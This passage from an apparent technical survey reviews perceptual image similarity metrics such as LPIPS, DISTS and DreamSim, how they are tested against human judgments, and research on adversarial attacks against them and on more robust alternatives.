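*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). LPIPS relies on networks that other researchers had trained for tasks such as classifying photographs, rather than on a simulation of vision. One common version uses AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

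To compute LPIPS, a program runs both images through AlexNet and records the activity in five of its layers. At each location in a layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one for each of its channels, which respond to different patterns. The program scales every list to length 1, so that the comparison depends on the mix of patterns and not on their overall strength. It then subtracts the two lists, squares the differences and multiplies each by a weight for that channel. Finally, it averages over the locations in each layer and adds the layers together:

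d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ Σ_c wₗ_c (yₗₚ_c − y′ₗₚ_c)².

Here y and y′ are the scaled numbers for the two images, l is the layer, p the location, c the channel and Nₗ the number of locations in the layer. In the standard version, only the weights w are fitted to human judgments, and there are 1,152 of them for AlexNet's five layers. Even without this fitting, features from several differently trained networks matched human judgments better than PSNR or SSIM did.

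The judgments come from the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity (BAPPS) dataset, which contains about 484,000 answers about which of two altered 64×64-pixel patches looks more like the original. Some patches have ordinary damage such as noise, blur or compression. Others come from neural networks, or from programs that enlarge, colorize or sharpen images. The researchers collected two answers for each training example and five for each test example.

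This is a two-alternative forced choice, but unlike the detection tests described earlier, it has no correct answer. A metric scores the share of people who agree with its choice, so it gets 0.8 if four out of five agree. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives human consistency as 83% and treats it as a ceiling.

A metric could in principle score above 83%, because it can match the majority every time, while an individual person is sometimes in the minority. If a share p of people prefer one patch in a pair, two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If the majority were the same size for every pair of patches, 83% agreement would imply a majority of about 91%, and a metric that always matched the majority would score about 91%.

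The LPIPS weights were chosen so that the patch people preferred would usually have the smaller distance. This procedure does not tie a distance of 0.1, for example, to a particular number of JNDs, so using LPIPS as the d in a rule requires a separate experiment to choose ε. BAPPS includes a smaller test that could help, in which people briefly saw two patches and said whether they were the same.

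### DISTS and DreamSim

Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS), which Ding, Ma and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies comparisons like those in SSIM to a network's features. One term compares the average strength of each feature across the two images, and another compares the features' patterns through their covariance. DISTS can give a small distance to two different patches of the same lawn, even though their MSE would be large, because the averages do not depend on where each blade of grass lies.

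Its designers fitted the weights to ratings in KADID-10k, a collection of 10,125 damaged versions of 81 photographs, and also trained it to give small distances to pairs of patches cut from the same texture. This second goal is a decision about which differences should count, and it suits some rules better than others. Two patches of grass may be equivalent in a film's background, but a viewer who compares them side by side will see that they differ.

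DISTS includes the raw pixels among its features, so only identical images should have a distance of zero. Ma and Fang (2021), in *Image Quality Assessment in the Modern Age*, point out that many metrics lack this property and call its absence an embarrassing flaw. With a metric that lacks it, even a threshold of zero permits some changes, and those changes aren't guaranteed to be imperceptible.

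DreamSim (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) is meant for larger differences, such as in layout, pose and content. Its designers used an image generator to make triplets of related images, and asked people which of two images was more like the third. They kept about 20,000 triplets on which people agreed unanimously. DreamSim combines features from three large pretrained networks, adjusted to reproduce these choices, and it matched the human choice on about 96% of the test triplets. This score can't be compared with scores on BAPPS, because the designers had removed the cases on which people disagreed.

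DreamSim is therefore a better candidate for a rule about pictures with similar content than for one about changes nobody would notice. The pictures in each set it was trained on plainly differ, so its human data contain little information about the smallest visible change.

### What a correlation with opinion scores hides

Most researchers test a metric against mean opinion scores. In a common version, viewers rate each picture as bad, poor, fair, good or excellent, and the experimenters convert the answers to numbers from 1 to 5 and average them. They then calculate how well the metric's output agrees with the averages. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the pictures:

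ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pictures and dᵢ is the difference between picture i's two ranks. A perfect match gives 1. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, usually after fitting a curve that converts the metric's scale to the viewers'.

A single correlation does not show where on the quality scale a metric makes its errors. If a metric ranks five pictures correctly except for swapping two neighbors, ρ is 0.9 whether it swapped the best two or the worst two. For a rule about unnoticed changes, only the best end of the scale matters. A metric could order bad, fair and excellent pictures almost perfectly and still be useless for telling an invisible change from a barely visible one.

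Some disagreement comes from noise in the ratings. In the test by Wang and colleagues, 25 people rated each JPEG2000-compressed image on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation of an image's scores averaged 7.3. The mean score for one image had a standard error of about 1.5 points. If two images' means differ by less than about 4 points, the data can't reliably show which one people prefer, but Spearman's correlation still drops when a metric ranks them in the opposite order.

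*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes comparisons that some researchers have designed to allow for this noise. One method, by Krasula and colleagues, first tests whether a metric can distinguish pairs of images that differ in quality from pairs that do not. It then tests, only on the pairs that differ, whether the metric identifies the better image.

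The choice of pictures and distortions is harder to correct for. Duanmu and colleagues note that rating datasets use at most a few dozen original photographs, and that the largest in 2021 had only about 10,000 rated images. A metric can look good because the dataset contains the kinds of damage it handles well. Researchers can't simply pool scores from separate experiments into a larger dataset, because instructions and viewing conditions affect how people rate. Once researchers have tuned many metrics on the same public datasets, a high score may also reflect a fit to those particular pictures.

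### The Video Quality Experts Group's first comparison

One way to prevent this kind of tuning is to collect the models before anyone has seen the ratings. The *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (VQEG, 2000) describes an early large-scale attempt. Ten organizations submitted models in August 1998, and VQEG reported results for nine of them. Several simulated early vision, including entries from NASA and the Swiss institute EPFL. VQEG added PSNR as a simple baseline.

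Eight laboratories collected 26,715 ratings of 20 video clips that had passed through 16 systems, such as compression software and analog recorders. Viewers compared each processed clip with its original. VQEG divided the material into four tests, one for higher and one for lower quality in each of two television formats, and compared the models on four measures of agreement with the ratings.

On three of the measures, eight of the nine models were statistically indistinguishable from one another and from PSNR. The ninth did worse, but its developers had assembled it in less than a month and called it incomplete. No model differed significantly from PSNR on the fourth measure, which counted predictions that missed the viewers' average by more than twice its standard error. VQEG concluded that none of the models could replace human viewers and declined to recommend any as a standard.

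"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than it sounds. The significance tests used one result per model from each of the four viewing tests, so each model contributed only four numbers. Such a small comparison can easily miss a real difference, for the reasons given in the previous section. The rank correlations do suggest that some models had strengths PSNR lacked:

| Spearman correlation with viewers | All clips | Lower quality | Higher quality |
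|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.786 | 0.766 | 0.764 |
| KPN/Swisscom | 0.803 | 0.829 | 0.709 |
| CPqD | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.669 |
| NASA | 0.786 | 0.752 | 0.715 |

Five models beat PSNR on the lower-quality clips, but none did on the higher-quality ones. VQEG provided these combined figures for information only, because different groups of viewers had rated the clips. Even so, they suggest that a model's advantage over PSNR on obvious damage may not carry over to small changes.

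VQEG suggested several reasons why PSNR performed well. The organizers had aligned every processed clip with its original and corrected its brightness and color, which removed the shifts that PSNR handles badly. The wide range of material may also have exposed weaknesses in models tuned to particular kinds of damage. Everyone watched from the same distance on similar screens, so models that could adjust for viewing conditions gained nothing from that ability.

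Narrow tuning can affect a model's results. KPN and Swisscom trained their model almost entirely on video in the 50 Hz format used in Europe. It reached a correlation of 0.866 on 50 Hz clips, the highest of any model, but 0.687 on 60 Hz clips, slightly below PSNR. Its developers said that retraining alone raised its 60 Hz performance to about the 50 Hz level. But they had already seen the ratings by then, so the new result was not an independent test.

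VQEG later released the clips and ratings to other researchers. VQEG warns in *Full Reference Television Phase I (FRTV-I)* that comparing models trained on these data with those submitted for the original test is misleading. The models did improve. According to VQEG's *Full Reference Television Phase II (FRTV-II)*, which covers a second test completed in 2003, the International Telecommunication Union judged four models that compare a clip with its original accurate enough to standardize.

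### Testing metrics as if they were observers

Hammou and colleagues tested 34 metrics in classic vision experiments, using each metric in place of a human observer, rather than measuring how well it predicts people's opinions of photographs.

In the detection test, a metric compares a plain gray image with one that contains a faint striped patch. The researchers vary the stripes' fineness and contrast. A good metric should give the same output for any two patches that people find equally hard to see, such as two patches each at twice its own human contrast threshold. The score is the correlation between the metric's output and the contrast expressed as a multiple of that threshold.

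The masking tests work the same way, except that both images contain a background pattern, either matching stripes or random noise. In the matching test, the researchers find the contrasts at which a metric gives equal outputs for coarse and fine stripes, then measure how far these are from the contrasts that people described as equally strong. The table gives results for six of the metrics. Higher values are better in the first three columns, and lower values are better in the last.

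| Metric | Detection | Masking by stripes | Masking by noise | Matching error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| DISTS | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

PSNR responds equally to coarse and fine stripes and ignores the background, so its scores show how well a metric can do without modeling these features of vision. SSIM does far worse than PSNR at detection because it reacts most strongly to very fine patterns, which people see poorly. MS-SSIM repeats the SSIM comparison on progressively smaller copies of the images, which largely corrects the problem.

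LPIPS does very well at masking, although it wasn't trained on masking data. Its features also reproduce a subtler effect, where a faint matching background makes stripes easier to detect, but at higher contrasts than in people. However, LPIPS scores slightly below PSNR at plain detection. Limits on image changes based on LPIPS might therefore be sensible in a patterned area but poor in a clear sky.

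ColorVideoVDP, a model of early vision, had the best detection score of all 34 metrics, partly because it contains the same formula for contrast sensitivity that Hammou and colleagues used to represent human observers. It scored much lower than LPIPS on masking by noise, where the test used measurements from a separate experiment. On a test of color, it was easily the best at giving equal outputs to gray, red-green and yellow-violet patterns that people see as equally strong. CIEDE2000, the scale behind the dental thresholds, did poorly on that test, but its designers calibrated it for small color differences and the test used large ones.

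No metric reproduced contrast constancy. People need more contrast to detect very fine or very coarse stripes than medium ones, but at high contrast all three look about equally strong. Models that adjust for contrast sensitivity tend to apply these differences in sensitivity at every contrast, which supports Wang and colleagues' 2004 doubt about extending thresholds to plainly visible damage. PSNR has the opposite flaw of treating all stripes alike even near the threshold, and it has the same matching error as ColorVideoVDP.

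Training a metric to predict ratings can also make it worse at things it already does well. One version of ColorVideoVDP adds a transformer, a type of neural network, to predict quality better. Its detection score is 0.26, compared with 0.89 for the original, and its error on the color test is 0.86, compared with 0.03.

Hammou and colleagues caution that these summary scores lose detail. For masking by noise, SSIM scores slightly higher than MS-SSIM, yet the detailed plots show that SSIM hardly responds to the background, while MS-SSIM does. They also had to assume a screen brightness and a viewing distance, because most metrics accept only pixel values. LPIPS, for example, gives a pair of files the same score whether they are viewed on a phone across the room or on a large monitor up close.

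### Do better classifiers make better metrics?

LPIPS takes its features from an image classifier, but a more accurate classifier does not always make a better metric. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) computed distances from the features of many networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and tested them on BAPPS. Agreement with people rose with classification accuracy up to a point and then fell. Among modern networks, the more accurate ones generally made worse metrics, and some of the best were shallow networks that the researchers had stopped training early.

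A likely explanation is that a classifier benefits from ignoring any difference that does not affect the label, such as a little blur on a photograph of a dog, while a perceptual metric has to register that blur if people can see it.

Networks differ in many ways besides accuracy, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. To isolate the effect of the training goal, Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions of a single network design on different mixtures of two goals: predicting an image's label and modeling which images are likely to occur. A setting α controlled the mixture, from 0 for labels only to 1 for images only.

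On BAPPS, the best version (α = 0.6) chose the same patch as people more often than any other network in the comparison, including ordinary classifiers. On the same-or-different test, it scored 57.5%, just behind the best ordinary classifier at 58.4%. The researchers also tried five other comparisons with people, including judgments of glossiness and the parts of an image that people use to recognize an object. Versions with a mixture of goals did best on all six.

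Mixtures could have won all six comparisons by chance. Nine of the 11 versions were mixtures, so if the winner of each comparison were random, a mixture would win all six about 30% of the time. It is more informative that four of the six winners had α between 0.5 and 0.6. The other two had α of 0.3 and 0.8, so even within one design, no single network matched people best in every comparison.

These results fit the idea that training only to predict labels discards information a perceptual metric needs. They do not show that the decline found in 2022 continues among today's classifiers, because Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the training goal, not the accuracy. However, Ghildyal and colleagues (2025), cited in *CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026), improved metrics for low-level similarity by using features from large general-purpose networks. Newer networks can therefore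 make good perceptual metrics, but high classification accuracy is a poor reason to choose a network.

### Fitting a metric to a particular task

A metric trained on small damaged image patches may not reflect what people care about in another task. Trinh and colleagues had 20 participants each try to recreate 10 target pictures with an image generator, revising the prompt over 10 rounds per target. For each target, participants then ranked the 10 results by similarity to it.

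The researchers kept AlexNet's features as they were and refitted only the LPIPS weights. For each pair of results, training penalized the metric unless the one the participant ranked higher was closer to the target by at least a small margin m:

loss = max(0, d(target, better) − d(target, worse) + m).

The Spearman correlation with participants' rankings rose from 0.432 for standard LPIPS to 0.524 for the new version, CLPIPS. A stricter measure, which requires the ranks themselves to agree, rose from 0.60 to 0.68. The researchers suggest that LPIPS had given too much weight to fine texture and too little to content and style, though they did not test this explanation.

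The researchers call CLPIPS personalized, but it uses one set of weights for everybody. If one person cares most about color and another about shape, it can only compromise between them. The researchers held back 30% of the target sets during training, but they say they have not directly tested whether the new weights work on unseen images. Because participants ranked results from their own prompts, the study also cannot show how closely two people would agree on the same set, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remains.

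Refitting a metric's weights changes which differences count, and the right weights depend on the rule. Someone recreating a picture may not mind a change in the texture of a wall, but a rule against visible changes has to cover it. Weights that make a metric better for judging recreations could make it worse for detecting visible changes.

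## Searching for images on which a distance is wrong

A metric can predict people's ratings of a fixed set of pictures well and still be badly wrong about pictures that someone finds by searching. A dataset usually covers a few dozen kinds of damage at most, but a 224-by-224 grayscale image can change in 50,176 independent ways, one for each pixel. The ratings give little information about how the metric responds to most of these changes.

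Searching for high scores also favors pictures that the metric overrates. Suppose 10,000 pictures look equally good, and a metric's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. The metric will be off by about 4 points on average for a picture picked at random, but it will overrate the picture with the highest score by about 19 points, because the largest of 10,000 such errors is typically almost four standard deviations above the average. A metric's correlation with ratings describes how it does on pictures picked without regard to its errors, whereas an attacker, or a program built to raise the score, will produce something more like the top-scoring picture.

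### Maximum differentiation competition

Researchers can use the same kind of search to test metrics. In 2008, Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli proposed a contest between two metrics called maximum differentiation (MAD) competition. The experimenter holds one metric's score constant and pushes the other's to its extremes. This produces two images that the first metric rates as equal and the second rates as very different. People then look at the images and decide which metric was right. Wang and Ma (2020), in *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment*, write the search as

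maximize f₁(x) − f₁(y), subject to f₂(x) = f₂(y) = ξ,

where f₁ and f₂ are the metrics' quality scores, x and y are the two images, and ξ is the level at which f₂ is held. They call f₁ the attacker and f₂ the defender.

We can work out the contest between L2 and L-infinity by hand. If a black 224-by-224 image is changed by an L2 distance of 510, the L-infinity distance can range from about 2.3, when every pixel brightens equally, to the maximum of 255, when four pixels turn white. The two changes are equal under L2, but viewers can see the white dots and will probably miss the brightening, so L2 is wrong. If the L-infinity distance is instead fixed at 8, the L2 distance can range from 8, when one pixel changes, to 1,792, when they all do. Viewers are more likely to notice the change to the whole image, so here L-infinity is wrong.

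Learned metrics are too complicated for this kind of reasoning, so a program has to search. Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, describe the procedure. The program starts from a noisy copy of the reference. It computes g, the direction in which a small change to the image would increase the attacker's distance fastest, and h, the same direction for the defender. It then removes the part of g that points along h:

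g′ = g − (g·h / h·h) h.

A small step along g′ increases the attacker's distance and leaves the defender's almost unchanged. Small changes in the defender's distance would add up over many steps, so the program corrects the image after each step. Stepping in the opposite direction from the same starting point gives the other image of the pair. The experimenter then swaps the roles of the two metrics and repeats the search.

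Three things can happen when people compare the images. If they prefer the image that the attacker rated higher, the images are a counterexample to the defender. If the images look equally good to them, the defender is correct on these images and the attacker's large difference in ratings is wrong. If they prefer the image that the attacker rated lower, both metrics are wrong.

Severo and colleagues tested LPIPS against their own metric, LASI, which describes each pixel by the weights that best predict pixel values from their neighbors. For ten reference images, the search found pairs of images at the same LPIPS distance from the reference, although one looked closer to it, and other pairs on which LASI was wrong in the same way. They presented the images for readers to inspect and did not use a panel of viewers.

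### Searching a fixed pool

Images made by such a search may look unlike anything a camera or compression program would produce, so it can be unclear whether the failures matter in practice. The search also works only for metrics whose gradients (the directions g and h) a program can compute. A group version of the contest, called gMAD, avoids both problems by choosing pairs from a fixed pool of images. A program scores the pool with every metric, finds images whose defender scores are almost equal, and picks the pair of them whose attacker scores differ most.

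Wang and Ma used gMAD to test and improve a blind quality model, which rates a picture without using the original. Their pool contained 100,000 damaged versions of 10,000 photographs. They compared the blind model with nine metrics that use the original, at five levels of quality, with the blind model as attacker and then as defender. Each combination gave up to 12 pairs, so one round could yield 1,080 pairs. Fifteen people rated the selected images.

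On held-out images from the KADID-10k dataset, the blind model's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.861 with people's ratings. On the images selected by gMAD, the correlation was 0.633. Most of the other metrics also did worse on the gMAD images. SSIM's correlation, for example, fell from 0.752 to 0.615.

Wang and Ma then retrained the blind model on the failures and searched again. The retrained model scored 0.818 on the new images, while the other nine metrics scored between 0.482 and 0.730. After another round of retraining, it scored 0.813 on a third set. Its results on the older datasets changed little. But the contest could find only failures that were in its image pool, which held 25 common types of damage, so it could not test changes tailored to a particular picture.

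### The most and least visible changes according to a model

MAD needs two metrics to compare, but *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test for a single model. The test computes the small changes to an image that the model predicts people will find easiest and hardest to see, and then measures how well people see them.

The calculation uses Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much noisy responses reveal about whatever caused them. Let f(x) be the model's responses to an image x, and assume that equally strong random noise affects each response. If A is the matrix that lists how fast each response changes with each pixel, the Fisher information matrix is

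J = AᵀA.

An eigenvector of J is a pattern of pixel changes e for which Je = λe, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. The model predicts that people will begin to notice this pattern when its size reaches

T = β/√λ,

where β depends on the amount of noise. (Strictly, this is a lower limit on the threshold, and the test assumes that people's thresholds are proportional to it.) The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the change that should be easiest to see, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue should be hardest. Consider a two-pixel image and a model with two responses, one equal to three times the first pixel and the other equal to the second pixel. The eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so the model predicts that people can detect a change in the first pixel at a third of the size they would need for the second.

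For a 224-by-224 grayscale image, J has about 2.5 billion entries, so Berardino and colleagues avoided storing it. They started with random noise and repeatedly computed its product with J, which gradually turns the noise into the most visible pattern. A similar calculation gives the least visible one. They call the two patterns eigen-distortions.

They made eigen-distortions for six photographs. In each trial, an observer saw the original and the distorted version for one second each, in random order, and said which looked more distorted. A staircase procedure varied the strength of the distortion over 120 trials to find the level at which the observer was right 75% of the time. The further apart a person's thresholds for the two patterns are, the better the model predicts what people see and miss.

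Three of the models were fitted to the same human ratings of damaged pictures, and they predicted held-out ratings about equally well. The correlation was 0.86 for a generic neural network with 436,908 parameters, 0.84 for a reweighted version of VGG16 (an image classifier), and 0.82 for a model of early vision with only 12 parameters. But in tests with 19 observers, the early-vision model's eigen-distortions were much further apart in visibility than those of the other two. Both networks did somewhat worse in these tests than early layers of VGG16 not fitted to ratings.

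One simplified version of the early-vision model had a correlation of only 0.74 with the ratings, yet it also beat both networks on the visibility test. Anyone choosing among these models by correlation would therefore have picked one of the worst for predicting small visible changes. The simplified version still had a form of gain control, which divides each response by the brightness of the surrounding area. The researchers suggest that the structure borrowed from biology helped by restricting what the models could learn from a limited set of ratings.

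The experiment tested only two patterns per model for each photograph, so a model could do well on it and still misjudge many changes in between. Testing more models also takes more of the observers' time, since four models require eight patterns per image. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, reduce this to two patterns for any number of models. For each model, they calculate

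log(d(ε₁)/d(ε₂)), with d(ε) = √(εᵀJε),

where ε₁ and ε₂ are two candidate patterns and d is the model's sensitivity to a pattern. They search for the pair on which this number varies most from model to model, and call the result principal distortions. Experimenters can then measure how visible the two patterns are to people, discard the models whose predictions are furthest off, and compute a new pair for the rest.

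Feather and colleagues tried this on the 2017 early-vision model and three simplified versions. For each model, they adjusted the strengths of the two patterns until the model rated them as equally visible. They then judged the visibility by eye, leaving experiments with observers to future work. For two of the simplified models, one pattern was obvious and the other invisible. The results for the full model and the simplest one both looked plausible. But the simplest one had done worst of the four in the 2017 experiment, so passing a test with only two patterns is weak evidence that a model is right.

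They also found that two image classifiers differed consistently across 100 photographs. AlexNet was relatively more sensitive to changes in textured areas, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth ones. Versions of LPIPS based on these networks might therefore permit quite different changes, even if they agreed with people equally often.

### Asking people about the cases where metrics disagree

Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) show how much the choice of images can matter. In *JLD*, they introduced the Jacobian Lens Distance, which compares images using features from an early layer of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. Its main term keeps the 64 directions, out of the 384 in which these features can vary, that most affect the network's output. The researchers found these directions without human ratings, but used such ratings to choose settings such as how many directions to keep.

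JLD and DISTS match human judgments about equally often on ordinary data. Among 387,603 pairs of damaged images from KADID-10k for which people had a clear preference, JLD matched that preference on 93.3% and DISTS on 93.0%. Saini and colleagues therefore selected 40 comparisons on which metrics disagreed and showed them to ten people, who could also answer that they couldn't tell. On the trials with a clear majority, people agreed with JLD in 24 of 28 cases and with DISTS in 14 of 26.

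This is a small sample. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 67% to 96% for JLD and from 33% to 73% for DISTS, so they overlap slightly. The result was more even in a gMAD contest, which selects images differently. Each metric exposed failures of the other at six of nine quality levels. For example, JLD penalized pictures with a displaced patch too heavily, and DISTS penalized strong sharpening too lightly.

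JLD's main term also misses some changes because it ignores 320 of the 384 feature directions. Saini and colleagues changed eight images in ways that mostly avoided the 64 directions it keeps. Measured by LPIPS, these changes were typically 14.5 times as large as random noise of the same pixel strength, but measured by JLD's main term, they were only 1.23 times as large.

### Tiny changes that reverse a metric's choice

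Some people have a reason to look for a metric's mistakes. For instance, someone who reposts a copyrighted picture may want an automatic check to rate it as unlike the original. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how easily an attacker could cause such mistakes. They took 12,227 comparisons from the BAPPS dataset in which all the human judges had chosen the same patch as closer to the original. They then altered that patch slightly, trying to make each metric rate the other patch as closer.

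One of their attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the metric's distance from the original, and moves every value a small step in that direction. It repeats this up to about 30 times, and no value can change by more than about 4 levels out of 255 in total. Another attack changes a single pixel, which it finds by trial and error using only the metric's output.

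In the table, the shares of reversed choices are fractions of the comparisons that the metric got right before the attack. The "right after PGD" column covers all 12,227 comparisons and counts those the metric got wrong before the attack as still wrong.

| Metric | Right before attack | Reversed by PGD | Right after PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 24% | 61% | 43% |
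| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 38% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 20% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG16) | 90% | 88% | 11% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 72% | 67% |

LPIPS matched human judgments more often than L2 did before the attack, and far less often afterward. DISTS was the most robust to PGD, but changing one pixel reversed two thirds of its choices.

A reversal can occur even when a metric does not overstate the size of a tiny change. L2 obeys the triangle inequality, so altering a patch by some L2 amount cannot change its L2 distance from the original by more than that amount. The reversals for L2 under PGD must therefore have occurred where the two patches were already almost equally far from the original. LPIPS has no comparable limit in terms of pixel changes.

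Ghildyal and Liu looked at the PGD images and found the changes satisfactorily imperceptible, and they also considered a one-pixel change suitable. They did not measure detection with a forced-choice test. The one-pixel change especially needs such a test, because a white dot in a dark patch can be easy to see. The patches were also only 64 pixels wide. On another dataset, PGD reversed 85% of LPIPS (AlexNet) choices at that width and 73% when the images were 256 pixels wide. For DISTS, it reversed 12% and 4%.

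An attacker doesn't need to know which metric a system uses. To fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS, Ghildyal and Liu slightly warped each patch and then applied 20 steps of PGD. They then tested other metrics on the same images. The changes reversed 43% of the correct choices made by LPIPS (VGG16), 33% for DISTS and 12% for L2.

### Systems trained or tuned to score well

Training an image-processing system on a metric is also a search, and it can exploit the metric's errors even if nobody intends it to. In a 2021 study, Ding and colleagues, who had developed DISTS, trained neural networks to denoise, deblur, enlarge and compress images. They used eleven metrics as training targets and asked people to compare the results. Metrics that discard much of the information in an image tended to make poor targets, because a network could get a nearly perfect score without restoring the image. Saini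 and colleagues cite this work when they warn that training a system on JLD's main term could exploit that term's blind spot.

Video engineers have met a similar problem with VMAF, a metric that Netflix introduced in 2016 and trained on viewers' ratings. Sharpening a video or increasing its contrast before compression can raise its VMAF score. Viewers may like a little of this enhancement, but an encoder tuned to raise VMAF can apply too much. The enhancement can also make one compression method seem better than another that is otherwise the same.

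In 2020, Netflix responded by adding a "no enhancement gain" version of VMAF, which limits how much enhancement can raise a video's score. It recommended this version for comparing compression methods and kept the standard one for judging overall quality, which enhancement can improve. The new version is therefore closer to a measure of fidelity to the source, while the standard one also gives some credit for visual appeal. The change addresses one known way to raise the score, but an encoder could still raise it in other ways.

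### Metrics that resist small changes

A more general repair is to limit how much any small change can affect a metric. *LipSim* (2023) builds such a limit into a neural network. It uses a network f that is 1-Lipschitz, which means that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of images, with both sides measured in L2. The network's output can therefore never move further than the image does.

Suppose a metric is the L2 distance between such outputs, and it places one picture 0.5 from the reference and another 0.9 away. If an attacker alters the reference by an L2 amount δ, the smaller distance can grow by at most δ and the larger one can shrink by at most δ, so the metric's choice cannot reverse unless δ is at least 0.2. LipSim uses the angle between outputs instead, but has a similar guarantee for 2AFC choices. The guarantee covers every change below the limit, including changes made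 by attacks not yet invented.

Adversarial training offers no such proof. A program repeatedly searches for small changes that fool the network, and then trains the network to handle them. LipSim's developers had earlier used this method to make R-LPIPS, a more robust version of LPIPS. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, applied it to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. For each training image x, their program looks for a change δ, of at most 4 levels per pixel value, that moves the new network's output as far as possible from the original network's output for the unaltered image. It then adjusts the new network to reduce

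‖φ_original(x) − φ_new(x + δ)‖²,

where φ stands for a network's output.

Croce and colleagues compared the resulting metric with others on NIGHTS, the set of image triplets used to develop DreamSim. Their attacks altered the reference image to make each metric choose wrongly. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched people's. The L2 limits on the attacks are on the 0-to-255 scale.

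| Metric | No attack | L-infinity up to 4 | L2 up to 765 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| LipSim (most robust version) | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| Robust CLIP, also trained on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 |

Making LipSim robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered images to 11 points below DreamSim's. R-LPIPS is even less accurate on them, though it was trained on the small damaged patches in BAPPS rather than on pictures like these. Robust CLIP is more accurate than ordinary CLIP even on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues suspect that its training suppresses fine details that carry little meaning and emphasizes features more like those people use. DreamSim is still slightly more accurate than robust CLIP on unaltered images, but it runs three networks instead of one.

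The robust networks are, however, less accurate than ordinary CLIP at classifying unaltered images. Extra training on NIGHTS made robust CLIP worse on unaltered images in a test of detecting pornography by its similarity to known examples. Without that training, robust CLIP correctly identified 92.2% of the unaltered images, about the same as ordinary CLIP. When an attacker could alter each pixel value by up to 8 levels, it still identified 75.0%, compared with 4.2% for ordinary CLIP. With the extra training, it identified 78.8% of the attacked images but only 85.0% of the unaltered ones.

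LipSim has a proof of robustness, whereas the evidence for robust CLIP is that particular attacks failed. Croce and colleagues found that longer attacks, and one that does not use gradients, were not much more successful. Robustness also depends on which images are compared. On BAPPS, the version of robust CLIP trained on NIGHTS matched people's choices 74.9% of the time without an attack and 30.2% under the L-infinity attack. Many BAPPS patches differ only by modest distortions, so a smaller change may be enough to reverse a choice.

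All of these repairs define a small change with an Lp norm, the kind of distance that perceptual metrics were meant to improve on. LipSim's guarantee uses L2, and robust CLIP's training used L-infinity. Croce and colleagues included the L2 attack to represent attacks the model had not been trained against, but both norms have the faults described earlier. For example, a one-pixel shift of a fine texture lies far outside both limits, so resistance to these attacks is no evidence that a metric handles such a shift well.

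An L-infinity limit of 4 can also permit visible changes. Brightening half of a smooth sky by 4 levels may leave a faint edge, and a metric trained to ignore all changes of that size could miss it. To train a metric to ignore only changes people cannot see, researchers would need a reliable way to identify those changes, which is what they wanted the metric to do.

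## Image distances as limits on an attacker

Most research on adversarial examples, including LipSim and robust CLIP, defines a small change with an Lp norm. An Lp ball is the set of all images within a distance ε of a reference image under that norm. Researchers adopted small Lp balls as the usual stand-in for imperceptible changes before anyone had tested whether people notice the changes inside them.

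### How the Lp ball became the standard

Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of their changes with L2. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy used L-infinity instead, reasoning that digital devices ignore changes to each value that are small enough. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, because what people see also depends on how many pixels change. The point about digital devices does not cover the limit of 8 levels out of 255 that later became common, since an ordinary image file records a change of 8 levels exactly.

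*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues) surveyed 32 papers on adversarial examples and found that 27 used Lp norms. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. The rest gave no justification.

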